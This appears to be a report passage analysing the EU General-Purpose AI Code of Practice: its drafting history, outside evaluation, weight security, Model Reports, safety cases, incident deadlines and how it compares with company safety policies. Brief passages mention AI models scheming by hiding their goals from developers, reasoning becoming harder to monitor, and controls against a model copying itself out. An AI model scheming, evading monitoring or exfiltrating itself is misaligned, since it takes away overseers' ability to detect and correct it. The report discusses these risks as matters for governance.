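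The second exemption applies when a company searches and finds no qualified evaluator. The third draft gave a public call of at least two weeks as an example of a proper search, and the final chapter gives one of 20 working days. The company must then count the lack of outside evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The final chapter omits the November grace period.

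The scope of the outsiders' work also narrowed. Under the March draft, they would have carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas the July text requires only model evaluations. These don't include judging whether the company has considered the right dangers or drawn the right conclusions from the tests.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. In July, the Chairs added written reasoning to the March requirement, but they also extended the exception for similarly safe models to cover the whole requirement.

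The text moved further from what companies wanted on outside evaluation than on any other provision. A company that releases a clearly more capable model now has to involve outside evaluators or show that it could not find any. Companies had more success in shaping the exceptions than in opposing the requirement itself.

### The required level of security

In the third draft, the Chairs kept RAND's Security Level 3 as the standard for protecting unreleased model weights. After participants complained that the rules were too prescriptive, the Chairs turned most of the specific security measures into examples, so companies could choose their own methods as long as they met the goal. Companies also had to work towards Security Level 4 if they could reasonably foresee attacks from a stronger class of adversary.

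The July text removed RAND's levels from the requirement. Each company now defines a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance against which a company may compare its measures in the Model Report.

The definitions limit how low a company can set its security goal. The goal must cover at least insiders and "non-state external threats", because the Code lists them after "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. The glossary describes non-state external threats as operations on the scale of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack, with major infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the company. The Chairs had much the same attackers in mind when they first chose Security Level 3.

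The Chairs also made the individual measures firmer than in March, partly reversing the third draft's concession to complaints about prescriptive rules. Signatories must carry out the measures listed in an appendix, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the model's weights, or use alternatives that achieve the same objective. They must justify any departure in the Model Report.

Two changes lowered the requirement. The final text drops the explicit duty to move to Security Level 4. It instead requires a company to take account of "other expected threat actors" in light of its models' current and expected capabilities. A company that expects a state to try to steal its model would have to include that state in its security goal, but the company itself decides whether to expect such an attempt.

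The second change exempts a model from protection under this Commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. However, the exemption can cover more models whenever somebody releases a better open model, regardless of the effect on overall risk. The Commitment also protects less than it did in March, when it covered unreleased "associated assets" such as training code and algorithmic insights as well as the weights.

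The published notes show that participants wanted more flexibility, but they don't identify who wanted the named level removed. Letting companies set their own goal made the rule's form more like a company's internal security policy, though the rule's minimum content stayed roughly the same.

### Concessions that did not last

The Chairs also reversed another change they had made in March. Many participants, "in particular providers", had complained that regular reviews of a company's compliance with its own Framework would create paperwork without making anyone safer. In the third draft, the Chairs removed the compliance review and kept only a review of whether the Framework was adequate. They restored the compliance review in the final chapter. At least every 12 months, a company must list any departures from its Framework and give the reasons.

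The Chairs also reversed themselves on the timing of risk assessments. In March they dropped a fixed six-month cycle to avoid "unnecessary work" and made updates depend on a material change. In July they restored a six-month update of the Model Report for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. These reversals are evidence that the text did not move only in the companies' direction. The first reversal also makes it easier to learn from practice, because a record of when companies break their own rules could lead to better rules.

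In March, the Chairs limited the duty to publish Frameworks and Model Reports to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk, which they said followed the AI Act more closely. In the same note, they observed that publishing these documents, or an equivalent, "already is a common practice in the industry". The final text keeps the necessity condition and requires only summaries. The Code therefore requires less than the Chairs believed companies were already doing, and a company that stopped publishing would have to resume only where publication was necessary.

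### The missed deadline and the calls for delay

The schedule slipped well before the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Slaughter and May noted that participants had expected the third draft in mid-February, nearly a month before it appeared. When the European Commission published the draft, it said in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the final Code "should be ready in May", without giving a day.

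Participants could comment until 30 March. The Chairs then had less than five weeks to read the comments, hold meetings and rewrite the text. They had needed eight weeks to get from the previous comment deadline to the third draft, and this time they also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. They still expected to revise several provisions, and in one note they mentioned a fourth draft. With this much work left, they were unlikely to finish on time.

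The deadline with legal consequences was 2 August 2025, after which the Commission could have replaced an unfinished Code with binding rules. The Chairs finished the Code about three weeks early. In an open letter in early July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the model developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission refused, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period.

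The Code's delay gave the companies a reason to ask for more time, since it is hard to prepare for unfinished rules. But two years was far more than a ten-week delay could justify. Providers of systemic-risk models had also known the chapter's main outlines since the first draft, although important details changed until the end.

### Which comments changed the text

In the March notes, the Chairs attributed changes in most of the Commitments to participants' comments, and some of these changes made the rules stricter. For instance, participants had found 12 months too short for keeping records of serious incidents, so the Chairs extended the period to 36 months in the third draft and to five years in the final chapter. Requests for clearer deadlines led the Chairs to adapt the Act's incident rules for high-risk systems, so a company now has between two and 15 days to make a first report,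 depending on the harm.

Objections about cost and workload also led to changes, as did doubts about whether there were enough assessors. The companies were best placed to make these arguments because they would bear the costs. As in the second draft, the notes on risk analysis, security and outside assessment do not cite any specific test result or incident as the reason for a change. The Chairs had little chance to learn how the Measures worked because nobody had applied them yet.

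It is much harder to tell whose comments influenced the text. The Chairs usually referred only to "stakeholders", which could mean Google or a small rights organisation. The AI Office could probably say more. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a form that one participant posted online, asked respondents to state their working groups and choose the sections they wished to comment on. The AI Office could therefore sort the comments by subject, but it did not publish the submissions. A few organisations published their own, but these are not a representative sample.

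Because the submissions were not published, several explanations remain possible for the most important changes of the last round. The compulsory search for risks to fundamental rights may have been a response to members of Parliament, civil society groups or legal advice from the AI Office. The drafters may have dropped the reference to Security Level 3 because of pressure from companies, or merely because they were reluctant to tie an EU text to an American institute's scale. Publishing the submissions, with trade secrets removed, would have let outsiders check how many participants asked for each change and what evidence they gave. The public knows that Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be removed from the compulsory list, but only because campaigners investigated the lobbying.

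## The Model Report: what developers must tell the AI Office

Signatories of the chapter must give the AI Office two main documents. The Framework describes how the company as a whole assesses systemic risks, which of them it accepts and what it does about the rest. The Model Report covers one model, or several related ones, and justifies putting it on the market. The chapter sets out what each document must contain, when it is due and when a company has to rewrite it. During the drafting, the Chairs learned about company practice largely from workshops and written comments. The two documents give the AI Office a more regular source of this information.

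### The Framework

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework describes in general terms everything the company does, or plans to do, to follow the chapter. Its most important part is the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. For example, a tier for cyber offence might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The company also has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps those risks acceptable. Where tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four that every signatory must assess.

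For each tier, the company describes the safety and security measures it would need once a model reached it. The company also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

Forecasts are among the few parts of a Framework that can be proved right or wrong. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2029 but reaches it in 2027, both the company and the AI Office can see that its models are improving faster than expected. The chapter does not require companies to check how accurate their old forecasts were, but they must consider the historical accuracy of similar risk assessments when setting safety margins.

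The rest of the Framework mostly covers procedure. It lists the points during development at which the company runs lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training. It also names who is responsible for which risks and states whether governments or other outsiders have a say in releases. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a sample for companies, the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It is based mainly on the chapter, but also on the common elements of companies' own safety policies and on a Californian law.

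A company confirms its Framework by approving it under its own governance procedures. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

Measure 1.3 requires the company to review the Framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release. The company checks whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is still adequate for the models it expects to develop and sell over the next year. It must do the review sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, or if a safeguard has become much less effective. Each new version of the Framework needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

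Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. The two-week rule applies to the Framework, but the chapter sets no waiting period for updates. On a plain reading, a company could therefore loosen a tier a few days before a release and send the new version to the AI Office afterwards. It would have to give its reasons in the changelog and justify why the risk was still acceptable, so the AI Office could see and question a late change. CSET overstates the protection when it argues that choosing the level in advance prevents companies from adjusting it to suit a particular release.

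### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report documents for the AI Office the full risk assessment that a company carries out before every release. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Measure 4.2 allows a release only if the company has found the risks acceptable.

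| Measure | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | Describe the model, how the company built it, how people use it and which principles it should follow |
| 7.2 | Justify why the risks are acceptable, state when the justification would fail and explain how it decided to proceed |
| 7.3 | Document the risk analysis, test results, safeguards and plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | Attach available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why no outsider evaluated the model |
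| 7.5 | Report anything about the model that changes the wider risks from AI |
| 7.6 | Keep the Report up to date |
| 7.7 | Give the AI Office access to it |

Measure 7.3, which takes up the most space, requires the company to provide all evaluation results that help in understanding the systemic risks, and to explain how it ran and scored the tests. The company must also compare the risks with its safeguards in place to the risks when testers bring out the model's full abilities. The AI Office can then see how much of the company's case depends on the safeguards. The company must also describe the safeguards' limitations. For instance, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to detect later.

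Measure 7.5 is the part most clearly meant to inform the AI Office about more than the model being reported. Developers would report, for example, a new way of improving capabilities, a much more efficient design, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. If one company reports that its model's reasoning has become harder to follow, the AI Office has grounds to ask whether other companies still rely on reading their models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. Companies have commercial reasons to keep much of this information private, so the AI Office would be unlikely to get it from published documents.

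Smaller companies may give less detail in the Report, and any company may refer to information it has already sent. In addition to the Report, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards under Measure 10.1. They keep these for at least ten years after release and provide them on request.

### Measure 7.2 and the safety case

The central requirement is "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The justification must include the company's safety margins, which allow for error because a model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, or users may find ways around the safeguards. A company whose model scores just below a dangerous tier therefore cannot simply treat it as safe. But the chapter only requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk"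 and sets no minimum.

The company must then list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made its decision, including whether external evaluators or other outside parties influenced it.

These demands resemble a safety case, which several British industries use to argue that a dangerous system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the usual definition in AI research to Clymer and colleagues, who describe a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The developer generally starts with a claim about safety and breaks it down into smaller claims, each with arguments and evidence. The developer also looks for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument might fail, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains.

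For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a beginner build a biological weapon. One smaller claim would be that the model gives no useful help with a certain laboratory step, and the evidence would be a test in which beginners with the model did no better than beginners without it. A defeater would be that the testers were poor at getting the model to help, because the test would then be weak evidence of what a more skilled user could get from it.

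A Model Report has the same basic features as a safety case, though the chapter never uses that term. The company itself has to make the argument for safety, support it with evidence and consider how it could fail. The two differ mostly in how much structure the argument needs.

A company does not have to divide its justification into smaller claims or show which evidence supports each one. It can write several pages of prose under Measure 7.2 and report its test results separately under Measure 7.3. If a test later proves unreliable, the AI Office may struggle to tell how much of the justification depended on it.

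The list of conditions is also narrower than a search for defeaters, because it covers only what might make a sound justification fail later, while a defeater can be a reason to doubt the argument today. Companies must discuss some present doubts elsewhere in the Report, under uncertainties, the limits of safeguards and safety margins, but they do not have to gather them into one list. The chapter does not require anyone outside the company to review the whole argument before release, since outside evaluators only have to test the model.

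In other respects, the Model Report requires more than a safety case published on its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. They found its main claim very broad, although it appeared to cover only severe harm from misalignment, where a model's goals differ from what people intend. It was unclear whether it also covered harm from mistakes or from human misuse combined with scheming.

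The reviewers recommended asking for an explicit statement of what a safety case is for, which decisions it supports and what share of the risks it covers. A Model Report should include this information, though outsiders may not see it, because the company must explain how it decided to proceed and justify its conclusions about each systemic risk it identified and about the overall risk.

The duty to update also helps, because a signatory has to revise the Report when the justification in it weakens. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, established practice in safety-critical industries is to use safety cases to manage risks over a system's whole life, but work on safety cases for AI alignment rarely treats them this way.

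One argument for leaving the form of the justification open is that prescribing it in 2025 might have fixed a method that researchers were still working out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that a truly robust safety case for an advanced model would be "extremely intricate and complex". It also treats safety cases as complementary to risk models, which trace the chain of events from a model to a harm. The chapter requires risk models and a written justification, but leaves it to the company to connect them. The drawback is that the AI Office has to compare arguments that companies have built in different ways.

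### A release in March 2027

Suppose a signatory puts its most capable model on the EU market on Monday 1 March 2027. It told the Commission on 18 January that the model met the conditions for systemic risk. These are its deadlines:

| Date | Latest point for |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Confirming the Framework |
| 22 February | Giving the AI Office the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 15 February |
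| 1 March | Giving the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 March | Giving the AI Office the full Report, if the company sent an interim one |
| 1 September | Renewing the Report, unless an exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | Reviewing the Framework |

In this case, both deadlines for the Framework fall on 15 February. If the company had notified the Commission earlier, the Framework would have been due earlier.

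A company must create the Model Report before release but may deliver it on the day of release, so the chapter sets aside no time for the AI Office to read it first. The Chairs had dropped the earlier deadline in the second draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says, imprecisely, that companies must submit the Report before release.

The AI Office may receive even less on the day the model is released. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim Report containing only the information under Measures 7.2 and 7.5, then deliver the full Report up to 15 business days later. The model could therefore be on the market for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the company's justification but not the test results behind it.

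The September deadline applies because this is one of the company's most capable models. The text does not specify when the six months begin, and the table counts them from the release. The company can skip the renewal in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last Report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
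- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk the company identified.

### When a listed condition fails

Suppose the company justified accepting the model's cyber risk partly by citing a test in which the model failed to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network without expert help. Under Measure 7.2, it wrote that this justification would fail if new software let the model complete the attack alone. On Monday 10 May 2027, university researchers publish software that does this, and the company's own staff get the same result.

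1. The company now has to update its Model Report, because a condition it listed has come true.
2. It repeats the full risk assessment, keeping any parts that are still valid, and tests the model with the new software.
3. It decides again whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and makes another assessment.
4. It writes the new Report with a changelog and approves it internally, say on Friday 11 June. The AI Office must then have access by Friday 18 June.

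In this example, the AI Office receives the new Report more than five weeks after the company's old justification failed. Measure 7.6 requires companies to finish an update only "within a reasonable amount of time", and the five business days for delivery start when the company approves the update. The measure does not require the company to tell the AI Office on 10 May that the justification has failed. The AI Office might find out anyway, since the researchers published their work, but it would have to recognise that the software met the condition in the company's Report.

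The rule is stricter if the company itself changes the model. If it gave the model new tools that materially undermined the justification, it would have to finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. This makes sense because a company can delay its own product change, unlike someone else's research.

A company would gain little by listing only vague or unlikely conditions, because Measure 7.6 gives other grounds for an update, including changes in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss, and better methods of evaluation. A precise condition is still useful, because the AI Office can check whether it has been met without waiting for the company's judgement.

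The same events may also require the company to review its Framework early. If the new software moved the model into a higher tier, the company would have to correct its forecast too. These duties fall on the company that wrote the Report. Other companies whose models could carry out the same attack must look at their own justifications, but the Code's text does not change.

### Reporting serious incidents

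The Model Report deals with what could go wrong. Commitment 9 covers what has gone wrong, and its deadlines are shorter:

| Harm from the incident | Days to make an initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

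The days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, is enough to trigger the duty. If the company in the example learns on Wednesday 16 June 2027 that criminals used its model in a serious breach of a hospital's network, it has until Monday 21 June to report the chain of events, the victims, the model's role and its own response. It could report later only in exceptional circumstances.

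The analysis of root causes can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, in this case by 19 July. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving it means taking steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the information that companies have to provide under Commitment 9. Because every company fills in the same fields, the AI Office can compare incidents more easily than Model Reports.

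The Code requires less reporting of near misses than of serious incidents. Its glossary defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company has to consider them in its risk assessments and may have to update a Model Report because of them. But Commitment 9 requires it to send the AI Office information about them only when it detects a pattern connected to a serious incident. If a safeguard fails but luckily no harm results, the AI Office may hear about it only through the next Model Report, or not at all if the company thinks its justification still holds.

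### Lighter duties for similar models

The exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can remove the need for outside evaluation, and it also reduces reporting. A company must still write a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies. But it does not have to publish a summary, and it can skip the six-monthly renewal if the exception covers every identified risk.

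The reference model can come from another company, as long as the signatory has "sufficient visibility" into characteristics such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Under the chapter, a signatory is assumed to have this visibility if it has everything it would need to assess the model fully, including the weights. The signatory must leave a wide enough safety margin in the comparison to account for any incomplete information about the reference model or uncertainty in the measurements.

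A reference model can lose its status, for instance when new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or carry out all the steps it skipped. Six months is a long time if several models relied on the same reference model, because the doubt about it may apply to all of them. The duty to update a Model Report still applies during this period, so a company with good reason to think its justification has failed cannot wait six months to update the report.

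### Standards that can rise without a new text

Many Measures require a method that is "appropriate" or "at least state-of-the-art" without naming one, and what meets these standards changes over time. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" that goes beyond best practice. An appropriate method may come from either, or from something newer, as long as it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

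Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so what companies must do can change without any change to the Code's text. For example, if companies tested a model's knowledge of dangerous biology with multiple-choice questions, and researchers then showed that supervised laboratory studies estimate the risk far better, those studies could become part of the state of the art. A company with a new model would then have to use one, or something as good. A company with a model already on sale would have to update its Report if the new method materially undermined the justification in it.

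The same standard applies to risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, methods of bringing out a model's abilities, and the Framework itself. Safeguards only have to be appropriate, so best practice may be enough. According to the recitals, however, taking appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that relies on best practice alone should therefore expect to defend that choice.

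Read literally, the definition makes best practice depend on what providers accept as best, not on what they do. A provider that dropped a safeguard to save money, while admitting that it worked better than the alternatives, would not lower the standard. But if all providers came to believe that the safeguard was useless, it would no longer be best practice, even if outside researchers disagreed. The AI Office has to infer what providers accept from their documents and conduct. If several providers dropped a safeguard together and each gave a technical reason, the Office would find it hard to prove that they still considered it best.

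The state of the art is harder for companies to lower because it includes research done elsewhere. Outside research is less of a safeguard where companies do the leading work themselves and keep it secret. The AI Office may then be the only outsider that can see that one company has a better method than the rest. It can also ask any signatory why it chose its method, since Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of these reasons.

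The recitals keep the second draft's principle of recognising more efficient methods that are at least as safe. Such methods now count as advancing the state of the art and deserve "consideration for wider adoption", but the chapter does not make anyone responsible for considering them.

### Who can learn from the Reports

The AI Office sees the most, because it gets the Framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. It can also request more samples of test results. Article 78 of the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send, including commercial secrets, so the AI Office cannot simply publish the Reports or pass them to competitors.

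Companies publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company initially decides whether publication is necessary and can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken its safeguards. CSET criticises this limited disclosure because it reduces public scrutiny.

The required contents of the summary are another weakness. In the summary of a Model Report, the company has to describe its results and safeguards in general terms, but the chapter does not expressly require it to publish the conditions under which its justification would fail, which is the part outsiders could help with most. In the example above, the researchers who published the software in May might never know that they had invalidated a company's safety argument. Publishing some conditions could help attackers,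 but a company could remove those and publish the rest.

Outside evaluators who get access to a model after its release also give the public information about it. Under Measure 3.5, a company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. The company's disclosure procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. An evaluator's paper may reveal a problem that the company left out of its own summary.

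Signatories have no right to read each other's Reports. The recitals encourage companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, but companies have no duty to do so. Only the AI Office therefore has the documents needed to make the full comparison of results that experimentalist governance relies on.

The AI Office also has a formal way to pass on what it learns. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks. If the AI Office noticed the same weakness in three Reports, it could warn all signatories in general terms, without naming the companies, and each signatory would have to consider it. The AI Office can also raise such matters in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. The Taskforce discussed post-market monitoring in July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic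 risks and copyright transparency*. Warning signatories in this way would be much closer to learning from practice than just receiving Reports.

All this depends on having enough people to read and compare the documents. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Chairs predicted that the AI Office would receive "unique information" from companies about how they manage risk. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for systemic risk. If each had several models, the AI Office would have dozens of long, technical Reports to read, many with updates. The Chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted the rules.

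The Chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They praised its current staff, but wrote that these people constantly faced urgent deadlines and that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They asked for a separate unit to do that work.

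## Did the Code go beyond what companies already did? (2025)

In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the third draft of the Code drew largely on companies' existing practices and earlier promises. In July CSET said that the final version of the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". The Chairs had tightened some rules and loosened others between the two versions, so the revision explains little of the disagreement. More of it comes from what each organisation compared the Code with.

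### Promises on paper and testing in practice

The Ada Lovelace Institute expected the Code to be "a useful compliance tool" for the time being, but not to raise standards much. It still saw value in turning scattered practices into one industry-wide standard, and it hoped regular updates would strengthen later versions.

The companies' own policies support this view, because they resemble the chapter in outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) compared the 12 policies that developers had published on severe risks from their most advanced models. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Eleven covered protecting model weights, eight set out when the company would hold back a release, and all 12 included plans to update the policy.

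The chapter resembles the companies' policies partly because both draw on the same commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. The Chairs used these commitments when they wrote the first draft. To that extent, the chapter repeats what governments had already persuaded companies to promise, as well as what companies had chosen to do on their own.

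CSET based its judgement on assessments of how companies managed risk. One of its figures comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded seven developers on evidence gathered between March and June 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. One expert reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting such capabilities in time, and wrote that they usually failed to explain how a given test related to the risk. Under the chapter, companies are expected to include much of this explanation in the Model Report, so even these three would have had to do more.

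The figure of three in seven overstates the gap among the companies that later signed. Three of the seven did not sign the Code. Two were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and the third was Meta, which refused. Of the four that signed the chapter, three already reported substantive testing and only xAI did not. The index also relied on what companies disclosed in public documents or in reply to a survey, so a company that tested its models but did not disclose it would have received a poor grade.

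CSET also wrote that acceptable risk thresholds were almost universally undefined. This is compatible with METR's count of nine policies with thresholds, because METR was counting capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. It does not specify how much risk of that outcome the company will accept. The chapter requires tiers based on capabilities, which most of the published policies already had in some form. It also requires the company to justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and according to CSET, hardly any company had worked that out.

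### The study by Stelling and colleagues

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It appeared on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code, but was based on the third draft. It reviews public documents, mainly safety policies and model cards, from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It lists the relevant passages under each Measure in the draft's 16 safety and security Commitments.

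They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the Measures. This is good evidence that the drafters were not inventing most of the subjects they regulated. The drafters later cut the Commitments from 16 to ten, mostly by regrouping them, so much of the finding probably holds for the final chapter too.

The result is weaker evidence that companies already did what the Code asked. A Measure could reach five companies even if most of the more than a dozen companies had nothing comparable. A passage can also be relevant to a Measure without meeting it. For example, Google DeepMind's policy said that the company "may use additional external evaluators" to test a model. This leaves the decision to the company, whereas the Measure on outside evaluation makes it the rule.

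Stelling and colleagues wrote that their report did not indicate legal compliance and took no position on whether the Code or the companies' policies were good. Its purpose was to give regulators and companies evidence of precedent. The report collects companies' written statements, which cannot show whether the companies kept to them.

xAI is an example of the gap between a policy and what a company does. In its draft policy of February 2025, the company planned to release an updated version within three months. The version that the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists is dated 20 August, six months after the draft. The draft also stated that xAI intended to test its future models on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities before release, and METR counted it among the policies with thresholds. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave xAI an F for risk assessment in July and advised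 it to publish the evaluations it had carried out.

### Eight requirements compared with company policies

The table below compares eight requirements of the final chapter with the evidence on company practice in mid-2025. "Common" means at least nine of the 12 policies covered the main element of the requirement. "New" means the main element, such as a date or a deadline, does not appear in the relevant passages METR quotes. A company may have done some of these things without mentioning them in its policy, so "new" is the least certain of the labels.

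| Requirement in the final chapter | Mid-2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers based on what a model can do (Measure 4.1) | Common | Nine of 12 policies had capability thresholds (METR) |
| Protection of model weights (Measures 6.1 and 6.2) | Common | Eleven of 12 policies covered it (METR) |
| Independent oversight of risk (Measure 8.1) | Some companies | Ten policies had rules on accountability, but not all kept oversight apart from product work (METR) |
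| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Some companies | OpenAI gave details of outside evaluations, but a reviewer found investment across the industry "minimal" (Future of Life Institute) |
| Free access for outside testers after release (Measure 3.5) | Some companies | An earlier OpenAI policy promised access for researchers and governments in general terms (METR) |
| Forecasts of when a model will pass the next tier (Measure 1.1) | New | Some policies mentioned forecasting or early warnings, but no estimated dates (METR) |
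| Deadlines for reporting serious incidents (Measure 9.3) | New | Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to inform governments in some cases, without deadlines (METR) |
| Unredacted reports to a regulator (Measure 7.7) | New | Anthropic planned to share minimally redacted reports, but only with some of its staff (METR) |

All three new requirements oblige a company to give a public authority specific information by a deadline. Companies had already written a good deal about how they would test and protect their models, but they had promised much less about what a regulator would be able to see. Google DeepMind, for instance, only "aimed" to share information with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. Both statements concerned dangerous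 capabilities, not harm that had already happened.

Forecasting had the closest precedents of the three. Google DeepMind planned tests to warn when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing, but such a warning covers only the next few months. Under the chapter, a company estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, which could be years away, and gives the assumptions behind the estimate.

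Company policies also differed from the chapter in some of the rows marked "common". Microsoft used qualitative thresholds in its policy and defended them as more flexible, while the chapter requires tiers to be measurable. A policy could also count towards METR's eleven if it covered the theft of weights only in general terms. The chapter's appendix on security lists 25 objectives, each with at least one specific control. The controls include background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights, and isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out. A company with a general promise may already have had many of these controls, but an outsider could not have learned which ones from its policy.

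Oversight varied most from company to company. Under Measure 8.1, a company is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management and an executive who does not run research or products monitors it. G42, a developer from Abu Dhabi, came fairly close with a governance board that included its heads of responsible AI and technology risk and its general counsel. Cohere's chief executive, by contrast, had delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product was safe. Cohere signed the Code, so if one of its models came under the chapter, it would have to add a separate monitor or show that its own arrangement allocated responsibility clearly enough.

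#### The required level of testing

Seven of the 12 policies promised to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, so the subject was familiar. But the chapter requires at least state-of-the-art methods for this, and it leaves open who decides where that standard lies. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, argue that the wider community of experts should establish it through scientific debate, so that provider practice alone does not decide. They propose three criteria:

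- **Availability:** the method is technically feasible, not just an aspiration.
- **Proportionality:** its effectiveness justifies the burden.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can check it.

On this reading, a requirement that looked familiar in 2025 could still go beyond what any company was doing. The first two criteria limit how far the standard can exceed current practice, because a method that nobody can yet carry out, or costs far more than it is worth, would not qualify. If the AI Office instead took the standard from the companies' own documents, the Ada Lovelace Institute's description would fit the chapter much better.

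#### Manipulation as a compulsory risk

Company practice is a weaker explanation for the list of risks that every signatory must assess. Three of the four risks had plenty of precedent, but harmful manipulation had very little. In METR's March 2025 table, only OpenAI and Nvidia covered persuasion or manipulation as a separate risk.

OpenAI replaced its policy on 15 April 2025. According to METR's December edition of the same comparison, the new policy tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion. Among the companies compared, only Nvidia still had a policy that treated manipulation as a separate severe risk, and Nvidia did not sign the Code. When the Chairs published the final text in July, none of the signatories in METR's comparison had such a policy.

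The Chairs had included manipulation in every draft, and they kept it after OpenAI, the only future signatory with such a policy, changed course. This is a small example of the Code keeping a requirement after a company moved away from it. It involves only one company, and OpenAI may have continued to address manipulation in other ways, such as through its rules for users. Still, if the drafters had only recorded what leading companies promised in mid-2025, they probably would not have listed manipulation.

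#### Where companies had promised more

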